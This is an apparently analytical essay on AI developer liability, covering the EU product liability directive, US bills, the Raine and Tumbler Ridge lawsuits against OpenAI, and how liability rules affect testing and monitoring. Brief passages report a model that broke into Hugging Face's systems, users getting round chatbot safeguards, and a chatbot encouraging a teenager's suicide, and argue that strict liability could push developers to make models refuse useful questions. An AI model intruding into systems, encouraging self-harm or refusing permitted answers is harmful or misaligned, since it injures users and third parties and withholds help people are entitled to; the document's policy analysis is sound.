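The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It defines software as a product, which avoids the dispute in *Garcia*. Its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's notice *EU*. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A model that went on sale before then stays under the 1985 directive, whose definition of a product did not mention software.

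A victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test.

The patient who got the overdose may still struggle to prove a defect in a model that only its developer can inspect. If the patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the model was defective if the developer refuses, if the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that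 they are likely. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

Like other disclosure rules, this one does not cover tests the developer never ran, and the presumption of a defect for refusing to hand over results does not apply to a developer that has none. But that developer would also have no test results to show a court inclined to presume a defect on other grounds.

### Defects that nobody could have found

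Manufacturers can escape liability if they prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Because this standard is objective, a manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. Suppose a published test would have revealed the tenfold dose error in two weeks, but the developer never ran it. The defence fails because the error could have been discovered, even though the developer did not know about it.

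In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that the 1985 version of this defence depended on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the producer knew or what was customary in its industry. That knowledge had to be accessible when the product went on sale. The court's adviser gave the example of a study published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European producer could hardly have been expected to find.

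The objective standard removes most of the advantage that careless developers would have if the defence depended on what each company knew. Some of that advantage may remain at the frontier of research, where a few large developers produce much of the knowledge about how models fail. If one of them invents a test that reveals a new kind of defect in its own model, it can hardly argue that the defect was undiscoverable. If neither it nor anyone else had done the research, it might have kept the defence.

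Under the European Union directive, whether a defect could have been discovered also depends on the scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer still controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. Developers of hosted models may therefore have to keep up with new tests after release. They also cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect first appeared after release if it came from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update within their control.

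Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the defence may differ between countries. Under the old rules, Finland and Luxembourg did not offer it. Countries that already exclude the defence can continue to do so if they notify the European Commission by the deadline. Countries can also remove it for new categories of product if they justify this in the public interest, so a country could in principle abolish it for some kinds of AI.

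### Who can use the directive, and against whom?

The directive would not help the dental clinics, because only natural persons can claim compensation and the loss of data used for professional purposes does not count. A person could claim if the worm destroyed their family photographs, or if they were injured because their dentist no longer had a record of their allergy.

A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. So the customer's crime would not reduce what the developer owed the patient. But the patient would first have to show that a model that writes worms on request is defective, and the directive does not settle whether it is.

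The developer could be liable for a defective component, and the software firm for the finished coding assistant. Each can be liable for the full amount, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model and sells it also counts as a manufacturer. A hospital that uses an unmodified assistant generally does not, so patients would have to sue it under national law. The exemption for free and open-source software applies only outside commercial activity, so it may not cover a company that releases a model's weights as part of its business.

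A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so businesses such as the dental clinics depend on each country's ordinary rules about fault and evidence.

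### New American statutes and bills

Texas has chosen the most demanding standard, which is proof of intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, among other things. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A developer would not break this law by carelessly releasing a model that writes computer worms, though victims could still sue it for negligence. The act also gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing.

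According to Nguyen and colleagues, the 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's AI Act divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, so it does not cover overdoses or computer worms. If a bank used a scoring model that discriminated against some applicants, a court would have to decide how much of the fault lay in the model and how much in the bank's use of it.

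Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025 but not passed that year, would make developers strictly liable when a model does something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it, provided neither the user nor an intermediary was at fault. The developer would pay if a model hacked a bank account after its user had innocently asked it to make money. The developer would not be strictly liable for the worm, because the customer asked for one, and existing rules would still govern such misuse.

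The main proposal in Congress is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* explains that the act would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* lists four grounds for suing a developer: negligent design, negligent warnings, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Strict liability would cover foreseeable misuse as well as ordinary use. Victims might prefer it because a negligent design claim would require them to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible.

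Deployers would have lighter duties under the AI LEAD Act. They could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the suit if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The bill would also apply to harm from before it became law. That would compensate more victims, but it could not make anyone test more carefully before releasing a model that is already on sale.

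The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists two more sponsors who joined in March 2026 but no recorded vote. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Hawley has since turned to AI agents that hack into computers. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, "If you break it, you pay for it", which is a fair summary of strict liability. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of such agents civilly and criminally liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

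Illinois lawmakers have proposed both more liability and less. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), introduced in February, would let people sue developers over defective designs, poor warnings and broken warranties. It would treat deployers as developers if they substantially changed the product or intentionally misused it. Senate Bill 3444 would protect the largest developers from liability for disasters if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Since recklessness requires awareness of a risk, liability for the most damaging accidents would depend on what developers knew, which would tempt them not to test.

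Congress could override the states, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself abolish negligence or product liability, which are still the basis for most claims against developers. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains.

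The table sets out what the person or state bringing a case has to prove.

| Rule | Defendant | Required proof | Does the company's knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American negligence | Developer or deployer | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm | No, if a careful company would have known |
| American product liability: consumer expectations | Maker or seller | The product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect | No |
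| American product liability: alternative design | Maker or seller | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | No, if the risk was foreseeable |
| California failure to warn | Maker or seller | No adequate warning of a known or knowable risk | No, if science could have revealed the risk |
| Aiding and abetting | Anyone who helps a wrongdoer | Someone else's wrong and substantial help with it | Yes: actual knowledge |
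| EU directive, from 9 December 2026 | Manufacturer, component maker or substantial modifier | Defect, damage and a causal link | No, but there is a defence if science could not have found the defect |
| Texas AI act | Developer or deployer | A forbidden purpose, such as encouraging crime | Yes: intent |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Developer and deployer | Unlawful discrimination, with fault divided between them | Depends on the discrimination claim |
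| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Mainly the developer | One of four grounds, including an unreasonably dangerous defect | Not for the strict ground |
| Rhode Island SB 358 (proposed) | Developer | A wrong by the model, with no user or intermediary at fault | No |
| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed) | Large developer that has published safety reports | Intent or recklessness, for disasters | Yes: at least awareness of the risk |

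## Does testing and monitoring give plaintiffs the proof that a developer knew?

Testing and monitoring often do give plaintiffs this proof. Families suing OpenAI cite its own test results and warnings from its monitoring software as proof that it knew of a danger, while OpenAI cites its testing as proof that it was careful. Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits will therefore discourage developers from looking for harm, but bases this on developers' incentives rather than on a known case of one that stopped looking.

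### One test report, two uses

Suppose the developer of the hospital's AI assistant asks it 10,000 questions about drug doses before release. Two of the answers recommend ten times the safe dose. The developer adds a notice telling staff to check every dose and releases the assistant. A patient later gets an overdose.

In court, the developer would present the test as proof of care, since it looked for the problem and warned about it. The patient's lawyer would use the same report to argue that the model makes this mistake, and that the overdose therefore probably came from the model rather than a nurse's typing error. The report also shows that the developer knew about the problem, so a court could add punitive damages to the compensation to punish the developer. Ramakrishnan notes that punitive damages are available when a company consciously disregards a known and substantial risk.

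Most claims against a developer don't require proof that it knew, so the report may affect how much the developer pays more than whether it pays. If a jury valued the patient's injuries at $3 million, it might award that sum against a developer that carelessly never ran the test, and several million more against one whose managers had read the report and done nothing.

A test report can also help the patient show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, as a negligence claim requires. A developer that ran no test can argue that a test might have missed the error anyway, but one that found the error and rejected a fix can't. Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove, which reduces what a developer gains by skipping tests. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, ruled that if an act is careless because it makes a certain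 kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

Courts could also examine the model itself instead of the developer's files. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose treating an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the care its makers took. A developer would then gain less by keeping no records, because an expert could still see which safeguards were missing.

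### The Raine family's case

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with the chatbot about self-harm. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they seek punitive damages and bring claims including strict product liability, negligence and failure to warn. Details from the complaint below are the parents' allegations.

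The Raines allege that Altman moved up the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present a new version of Gemini. Citing press reports, they say OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. They also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Without those requests, the Raines would have needed other evidence to persuade a jury that a week was too short.

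They also rely on OpenAI's monitoring. Its moderation software scored each message for signs of self-harm and other dangers. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Yet the software never ended a conversation or notified his parents. It also wrongly gave the last picture he uploaded a self-harm risk of 0%.

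A court may have to decide whether a score that no employee reads counts as the company's knowledge. If it does, any developer whose software scores every message knows a great deal about its users, but if it doesn't, a developer can avoid knowing by making sure nobody reads the scores. The Raines don't need to win this point on every claim, because negligence and California's rule on warnings also cover what OpenAI should have known. The flags matter most for punitive damages, where the Raines must show "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users.

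The Raines also cite as evidence that ChatGPT refuses requests for song lyrics and the full text of books because of copyright. They argue that OpenAI could have used the same kind of refusal for conversations about suicide, and that it did so until it changed ChatGPT's rules in May 2024.

In August 2025 OpenAI published safety results for a newer model, GPT-5, that included a new test of GPT-4o. The Raines say that GPT-4o had scored 100% on refusing to give self-harm instructions when tested with single questions, but only 73.5% when tested with longer conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The Raines treat the post as an admission that OpenAI had known about the flaw and hidden it.

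This evidence is weaker than they suggest. OpenAI published the new score four months after Adam died, and wrote that it had learned about the problem "over time", without saying when. The score is better evidence that OpenAI could have known about the flaw than that it did know, because a test with longer conversations in 2024 might have revealed it. Even so, OpenAI gave the Raines some of their best evidence by running a more realistic test and publishing the result.

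In its November 2025 answer to the suit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said it had "engaged in thorough testing", including tests related to users' mental health, and that GPT-4o had passed, "as shown by the safety scorecard" it publishes. The Raines rely instead on the later score.

OpenAI also argues that Section 230, a statute that has largely shielded online platforms from lawsuits, bars the family's claims, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company says Adam broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get round the safeguards.

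According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI can count these replies only because it has the conversations. The figure suggests that the safeguards often worked, but also that the software had detected signs of danger each time.

The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the coordinated San Francisco cases. The families were still fighting OpenAI there at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the other complaints also describe hurried testing. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut the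 testing short. If a court accepts this allegation, a company that sits on a partner's safety board could be liable for what it learns there.

### Flagged eight months before a shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then went to her former school and killed an educational assistant and five children before taking her own life. In June 2025 OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence, but the company did not alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

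The province sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in September. It alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation is based on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal. The province is seeking damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

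Survivors and families have also sued, bringing the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' and families' suits by 18 September.

The flag distinguishes this case from the one over the Florida State shooting, where OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned. In Tumbler Ridge, staff had apparently read enough of one person's conversations to worry about her. That is close to the specific knowledge that record companies tried to give Cox with their notices, but here it came from OpenAI's own monitoring.

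Knowing about a danger does not automatically create a duty to report it. American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A court might not extend that exception to a chatbot company. Even if it did, the plaintiffs would have to show that a warning in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting the following February.

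A duty to report could also expose many innocent users to the police. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the conflict between reporting threats of violence and protecting users' confidentiality. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and its software flags 90 of them along with one in every thousand other users. About 100,000 of the 100,090 people flagged would be harmless. Human reviewers can narrow the list, as OpenAI's staff apparently did, but each review gives the company more knowledge that a plaintiff might later use.

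A developer that had to act only on users its staff had already identified as dangerous could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers. It would gain much less from doing so if it also had to act on users whom careful monitoring would have identified. One of the Florida State plaintiffs makes this broader kind of claim against OpenAI, complaining that ChatGPT did not flag or report the gunman's conversations. OpenAI also faces a separate suit for not acting on a flag.

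### Why a developer might prefer not to find out

Ramakrishnan accepts that a company can use its diligence as proof of care, but argues that the record also gives plaintiffs' lawyers evidence of causation and awareness. A company that finds one worrying result may not want to weigh it carefully, tell anyone about it or investigate further. Bad publicity also discourages research, so liability adds to a problem that would exist anyway.

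Wendy Wagner wrote about this problem in 1997 in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, which Ramakrishnan cites. Someone who sues over a toxic product normally has to prove that it caused their illness. A manufacturer might, for example, be deciding whether to pay for a study of whether its solvent causes kidney cancer. Finding no link would give the company some reassurance, but finding one would give every worker with kidney cancer evidence for a lawsuit. Without the study, a worker who falls ill 20 years later may be unable to prove that the solvent was the cause. Margaret Berger, whom Ramakrishnan also cites, similarly explained why a company might rationally decide that it was not in its interest "to test and disclose".

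AI developers may find it harder to stay ignorant than solvent makers. A cancer study can take decades, whereas outsiders can test a chatbot within days of its release. But they can't read its users' conversations.

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse in AI than in other industries because regulators can make manufacturers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods test products or report hazards, while AI developers have no comparable rules to follow. But new statutes in California and New York, which Ramakrishnan also mentions, narrow this difference by requiring the largest developers to adopt safety protocols.

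Replacing negligence with strict liability would solve only part of the problem, in Ramakrishnan's view. A plaintiff would no longer need the developer's files to prove carelessness, but would still want them, because evidence of bad behaviour can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. (Ramakrishnan has other objections to strict liability, including its weak effect on companies that a disaster would bankrupt.)

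Evidence of causation would also become more dangerous to the developer, because it could no longer win by showing that it had been careful.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing whether to release a model's weights. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it may have logs showing who used the model in a cyberattack. If it releases the weights, victims will often be unable to prove which model the attacker used. This difficulty of proof rewards the riskier choice under either rule, but under negligence a jury might find that releasing the weights was careless.

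### When testing makes the harm easier to trace

The effect on testing can be large enough to change a company's decision. Suppose that victims in the example of the $2 million test can trace harm to the developer only 40% of the time, rather than always. Under strict liability, releasing the model untested would then cost the developer $4 million on average. Testing would cost $2.4 million for the test and occasional fix, plus $0.8 million in damages for hazards that the test missed. That total of $3.2 million is less than $4 million, so the developer would test.

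Now suppose the test records help victims because the developer has kept thousands of samples of code that the model wrote during the test, and an expert can compare them with a worm's code. If the chance of tracing the harm rises to 90% as a result, damages for missed hazards rise to $1.8 million and the total cost of testing to $4.2 million. The developer then saves $0.2 million by not testing, even though the test would still prevent $8 million of expected harm for $2.4 million.

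| Rule | Release without testing | Test, with 40% of harm traced | Test, with 90% of harm traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $4m | $3.2m | $4.2m |
| Negligence, if skipping the test is a fault | $4m | $2.4m | $2.4m |
| Actual knowledge | $0 | $2.4m | $2.4m |

With these numbers, a strictly liable developer would test only if the records raised tracing to less than 80%. Under negligence it would test either way, because a court would not hold a careful developer liable for a hazard its test had missed. That assumes courts can recognise a careful test. The Raines' criticisms of OpenAI's testing show how a plaintiff might attack a test as too short or too unrealistic. If juries rejected the developer's test half the time, testing would cost it $3.3 million with 90% tracing, still less than the $4 million cost of not testing.

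The increase from 40% to 90% is probably too large for most tests before release. Samples of code may not identify a worm's author, whereas usage logs can show which account asked for it. So the danger is greater for monitoring than for testing. It's also greater for misuse than for failures, which victims can often trace without help, as Adam Raine's parents did when they found his conversations on his own devices.

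A developer could run the test and delete the records, but it would then lose its proof that it took care. Under strict liability, that proof matters much less, except as a defence against punitive damages, so the developer would be more tempted to delete the records.

### Have companies stopped research or hidden it?

In a court filing that became public in 2025, American school districts suing social media companies described a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts alleged that Meta then ended the research without publishing it. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. If the allegation is true, hiding the study didn't keep it out of court, and another company might conclude that it is safer not to start one.

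The same could happen to AI developers as lawsuits give plaintiffs access to their files. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026, and many of the claims that eight states have since brought against OpenAI resemble those against Meta, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

Companies that suffer a cyberattack often have their lawyers commission the investigation, hoping that legal privilege will keep the report confidential. But in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a report that the bank's lawyers had commissioned from the security firm Mandiant to customers suing over a data breach. A company that expects such a ruling may ask its investigators to write less down, which also leaves its engineers with less to learn from.

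The Raines allege that OpenAI cut its testing of GPT-4o short to beat Google, which, even if true, is not evidence that it was trying to avoid creating evidence. Strict liability or negligence could have discouraged that decision by making a hurried release more expensive. OpenAI also retested GPT-4o in a more demanding way and published the lower score, which a company determined to avoid evidence would not have done. But it published that score before the Raines sued, so the publication doesn't show how willing OpenAI is to release such results now that plaintiffs are using them in court.

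## Would strict liability make AI developers test more carefully?

Strict liability would probably make developers test more for hazards when victims can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can afford to pay for it. In the $2 million test example, the developer tests only if it expects to pay for more than 30% of the harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that strict liability would also cover dangers that no known precaution removes. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can cover these dangers too, and that strict liability would push developers to withhold useful models and answers.

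### Can releasing a model be careless in itself?

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to check whether an AI developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether the model should have been built with the abilities it has. Weil compares this to a case in which an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian. A court would ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have done.

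Those techniques may not be good enough. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes a developer that does all the standard testing, but someone still gets round the safeguards and runs a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable for negligence, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Under strict liability it would have to pay, so it would have a reason to wait for better safeguards.

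Suppose the hazard in our example has no fix. The developer can prevent the harm only by withholding the model, which would otherwise earn it $20 million.

| Rule | Average profit if it releases the model untested | Average profit if it tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10m | $14.4m |
| Negligence, if a court can call the release careless | $10m | $16.4m |
| Negligence, if a court looks only at standard precautions | $20m | $18m |

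In the last row, which is the case Weil expects, the developer has taken every standard precaution and owes nothing. It would release the model whatever the test result, so spending $2 million on the test would be a waste.

Ramakrishnan thinks the middle row is closer to the law. Courts do ignore some choices about whether to do something risky at all, such as a truck driver's decision to take a longer road to the shop for the scenery, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. It does not accept the release of dangerous AI in the same way. Courts have also treated some activities as careless in themselves. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that people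 should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk.

Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions, perhaps because the other argument would appal a jury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer should not escape liability just because the exact chain of events was new.

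The drug case only partly supports Ramakrishnan, because liability there depends on what the company knew or should have known. If no test available at the time could have revealed a hazard, a developer might still persuade a court that releasing the model was reasonable. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm anyway, which would give it a reason to fund research into new tests or delay the release.

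### Whose estimate of the risk counts?

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Weil considers this an argument for liability, because a regulator has to estimate the danger before it can write sensible rules, whereas a court can wait until someone has been harmed. The amount a developer pays then depends on how much harm its model has done.

A court can wait until harm has occurred, but the developer has to decide whether to test beforehand, using its own estimate of the risk. Suppose critics correctly put the chance of a hazard at 10% and the developer puts it at 2%. Under strict liability, the developer then expects to pay $2 million if it does not test and $2.48 million if it does, so it skips the test. It would also skip the test under negligence, where it would expect testing to cost $2.08 million. With these numbers, the developer would test under strict liability only if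 it thought the chance of a hazard was above about 2.6%.

Liability relies on the developer's judgment instead of requiring agreement. This helps if developers understand their models better than anyone else does, as Weil believes, but not if they are too optimistic. A developer may well revise its estimate after paying for one disaster, but too late to help the first victims.

### Misuse: refusing can be cheaper than testing

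Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. Another imagined model makes sending emails much more efficient, and a user sends malware with it. Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that the developer should have to pay in either case, but a general rule of strict liability for misuse would require it.

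The deeper problem is that developers pay for all the harm under this rule but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take. Each answer is worth $2 to the person who asked and earns the developer 10 cents. One of the million uses the answer to take an overdose, a loss of $1 million. The answers do $2 million of good and $1 million of harm, so the chatbot should keep giving them. (The example is Ramakrishnan's, but the numbers are invented.)

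A strictly liable developer would earn $100,000 from these answers and pay $1 million in damages, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, it would owe nothing if a court thought answering was reasonable, and it would keep answering.

A strictly liable developer can also refuse requests instead of testing. Suppose $300,000 of testing would let it train the model to recognise the one dangerous user, preventing $1 million of harm. The developer would not pay for that testing, because refusing everyone costs it only $100,000 in revenue.

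A negligence rule would not solve this problem. A court could well find the developer careless for answering without the $300,000 of testing, and the developer would then refuse everyone for the same reason. Negligence protects useful answers only if the developer took every worthwhile precaution or a judge rules that it owed no duty of care. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, but does not suggest that developers should escape all liability for misuse.

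Weil replies that if AI is worth its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to continue at roughly the same pace, with customers paying higher prices. In the example, the developer would keep answering if it could charge more than $1 a question. Charging that much is realistic for a firm that sells software to hospitals, but much less so for one that offers a free chatbot. Ramakrishnan points out that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production, even though they did far more good than harm.

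### Subsidies, or strict liability only for the worst dangers

Weil and Shavell both propose that governments subsidise activities whose benefits go largely to other people. Companies could then pay for all the harm they cause without abandoning worthwhile activities.

Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change how a model answers. The developer in the medicine example could take a government grant of $1.9 million and still refuse every question about doses. To change that, the government would have to pay $1.90 for each answer about doses, and set other prices for advice on tenancy law or help with code. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will attempt this soon, or that any should.

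Subsidies for safety research are more practical, and Weil recommends them even alongside strict liability. If one developer invents a better test, its competitors can copy it, so each developer has too little reason to fund such work, even if it would have to pay for the harm its own model causes.

Strict liability could also be narrower. American law already applies it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because a serious risk may remain even when everyone takes reasonable care. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) adds that AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do. If strict liability covered only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, it would not affect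 programming lessons or answers about medicine.

Ramakrishnan sees two legal obstacles. Courts have generally applied this rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, so someone who sets off dynamite is strictly liable but the shop that sold it is not. The rule also tends to exclude activities in common use, and building dangerous models could become one, since more and more companies will be able to do it. Legislatures could remove both obstacles by statute.

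Deciding which abilities count would still be hard. A model might be able to attack a power grid on its own, find flaws in sophisticated software or find flaws in simple software. Ramakrishnan argues that we can separate these only by comparing how much harm each is likely to do, which is what a negligence court does anyway. The ability to find flaws also helps the people who repair them. If attackers already have similar models, releasing another one might prevent more attacks than it enables.

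This objection is stronger for hacking than for biology. Programmers need a model that finds flaws in code, but very few honest people need one that designs new pathogens by itself. A statute that named two or three abilities like the latter would suppress little useful work. It would also give developers a reason to test for those abilities, since they would be liable even if they didn't know their model had them.

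### Failures, clear and arguable

Ramakrishnan is more open to strict liability when the model itself misbehaves. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself or an agent steals money, the behaviour is already strong evidence that the developer was careless. Strict liability for such failures would seldom punish a careful developer. (Ramakrishnan would nevertheless prefer to add a malfunction doctrine to negligence.)

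Other failures are harder to classify. Suppose doctors working alone miss 500 serious illnesses among 100,000 patients, and doctors who consult a medical chatbot miss 300. In some of those 300 cases, the chatbot suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Strict liability would make the developer pay for those mistakes without crediting it for the 200 illnesses the chatbot helped catch. The developer would have a strong reason to test and improve the chatbot, but also a reason to sell something other than medical advice.

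Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns of a "perfection tax" on safety measures. It would arise if the law treated any departure from what a developer intended as a malfunction and made the developer strictly liable for it. A filter meant to stop all instructions for self-harm would then malfunction whenever it let one through, even if it stopped 99.9% of them. A developer that had never built a filter might be better off, because it would have expressed no such intention. A court could avoid this problem by defining failure by what the public is entitled to expect instead of what the developer intended.

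Strict product liability would also miss some failures because it applies only to products a company sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that keeps a model for its own use as a sales agent. The model talks to people on message boards and encourages one man's delusions about his brother, whom he then attacks. Nobody has bought or received the model, so only negligence applies. The same is true if an insider steals a model from a developer with poor security. Product liability would therefore not give a developer much more reason to test a model before using it internally, as OpenAI had done with the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. A rule for abnormally dangerous activities could cover such cases because it does not require a sale.

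### Should the developer pay for the deployer's mistakes?

Suppose a university obtains a model's weights and carelessly trains it further to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the patient should be able to sue the university, but not the original developer unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. A developer that had to pay for every customer's mistakes might stop sharing its models for such purposes. It could also have trouble buying insurance, since nobody can list everything customers might do with a general-purpose model. Courts have given similar reasons for not making the manufacturer of a sound component pay when another company builds it into a defective product.

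The opposite approach is to make only the developer pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours developer liability that is "strict, limited, and exclusive" for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Damages would be capped, and no one else could be held liable.

Holding only the developer liable would be a mistake for ordinary failures. Suppose a hospital pays $20,000 a year for a pharmacist to check the doses its AI assistant recommends, and the checks prevent one overdose a year that would do $100,000 of harm. If patients could sue only the developer, the hospital could save $20,000 by dropping the checks. The developer could require the checks by contract, but it would then have to monitor thousands of hospitals. Exempting the hospital from liability would matter less for a catastrophe that no hospital could have prevented.

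Developers and deployers can each find hazards that the other would miss, so a single rule for every AI injury is unattractive. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against applying strict liability to all AI injuries. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special statutes, depending on the application and the type of harm. Their approach makes sense, although victims and companies would spend more time arguing about which rule applied. Even the Rhode Island bill, which Weil helped to design, does not cover misuse.

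### What comes out at a trial about fault

Under a negligence rule, a plaintiff has to prove that the company was careless, so the plaintiff's lawyers look for skipped tests, ignored warnings and arguments among managers. Ramakrishnan discusses an argument by the law professors Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that negligence therefore brings more information to light than strict liability. Publicity about the company's behavior harms its reputation, and some studies suggest that this harm deters companies more than having to pay damages. In the car industry, plaintiffs' investigations have helped to start recalls.

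Ramakrishnan doubts that much of this information would be lost under strict liability, because plaintiffs would still want it to support claims for punitive damages, as the Raine family does. Ramakrishnan also thinks it is unfair to make an injured person with a strong case do extra work for the public's benefit.

According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks that having to prove carelessness caused the injury is a serious obstacle in AI cases because models are so opaque. But courts sometimes relax that requirement, as Calabresi did in *Zuchowicz*.

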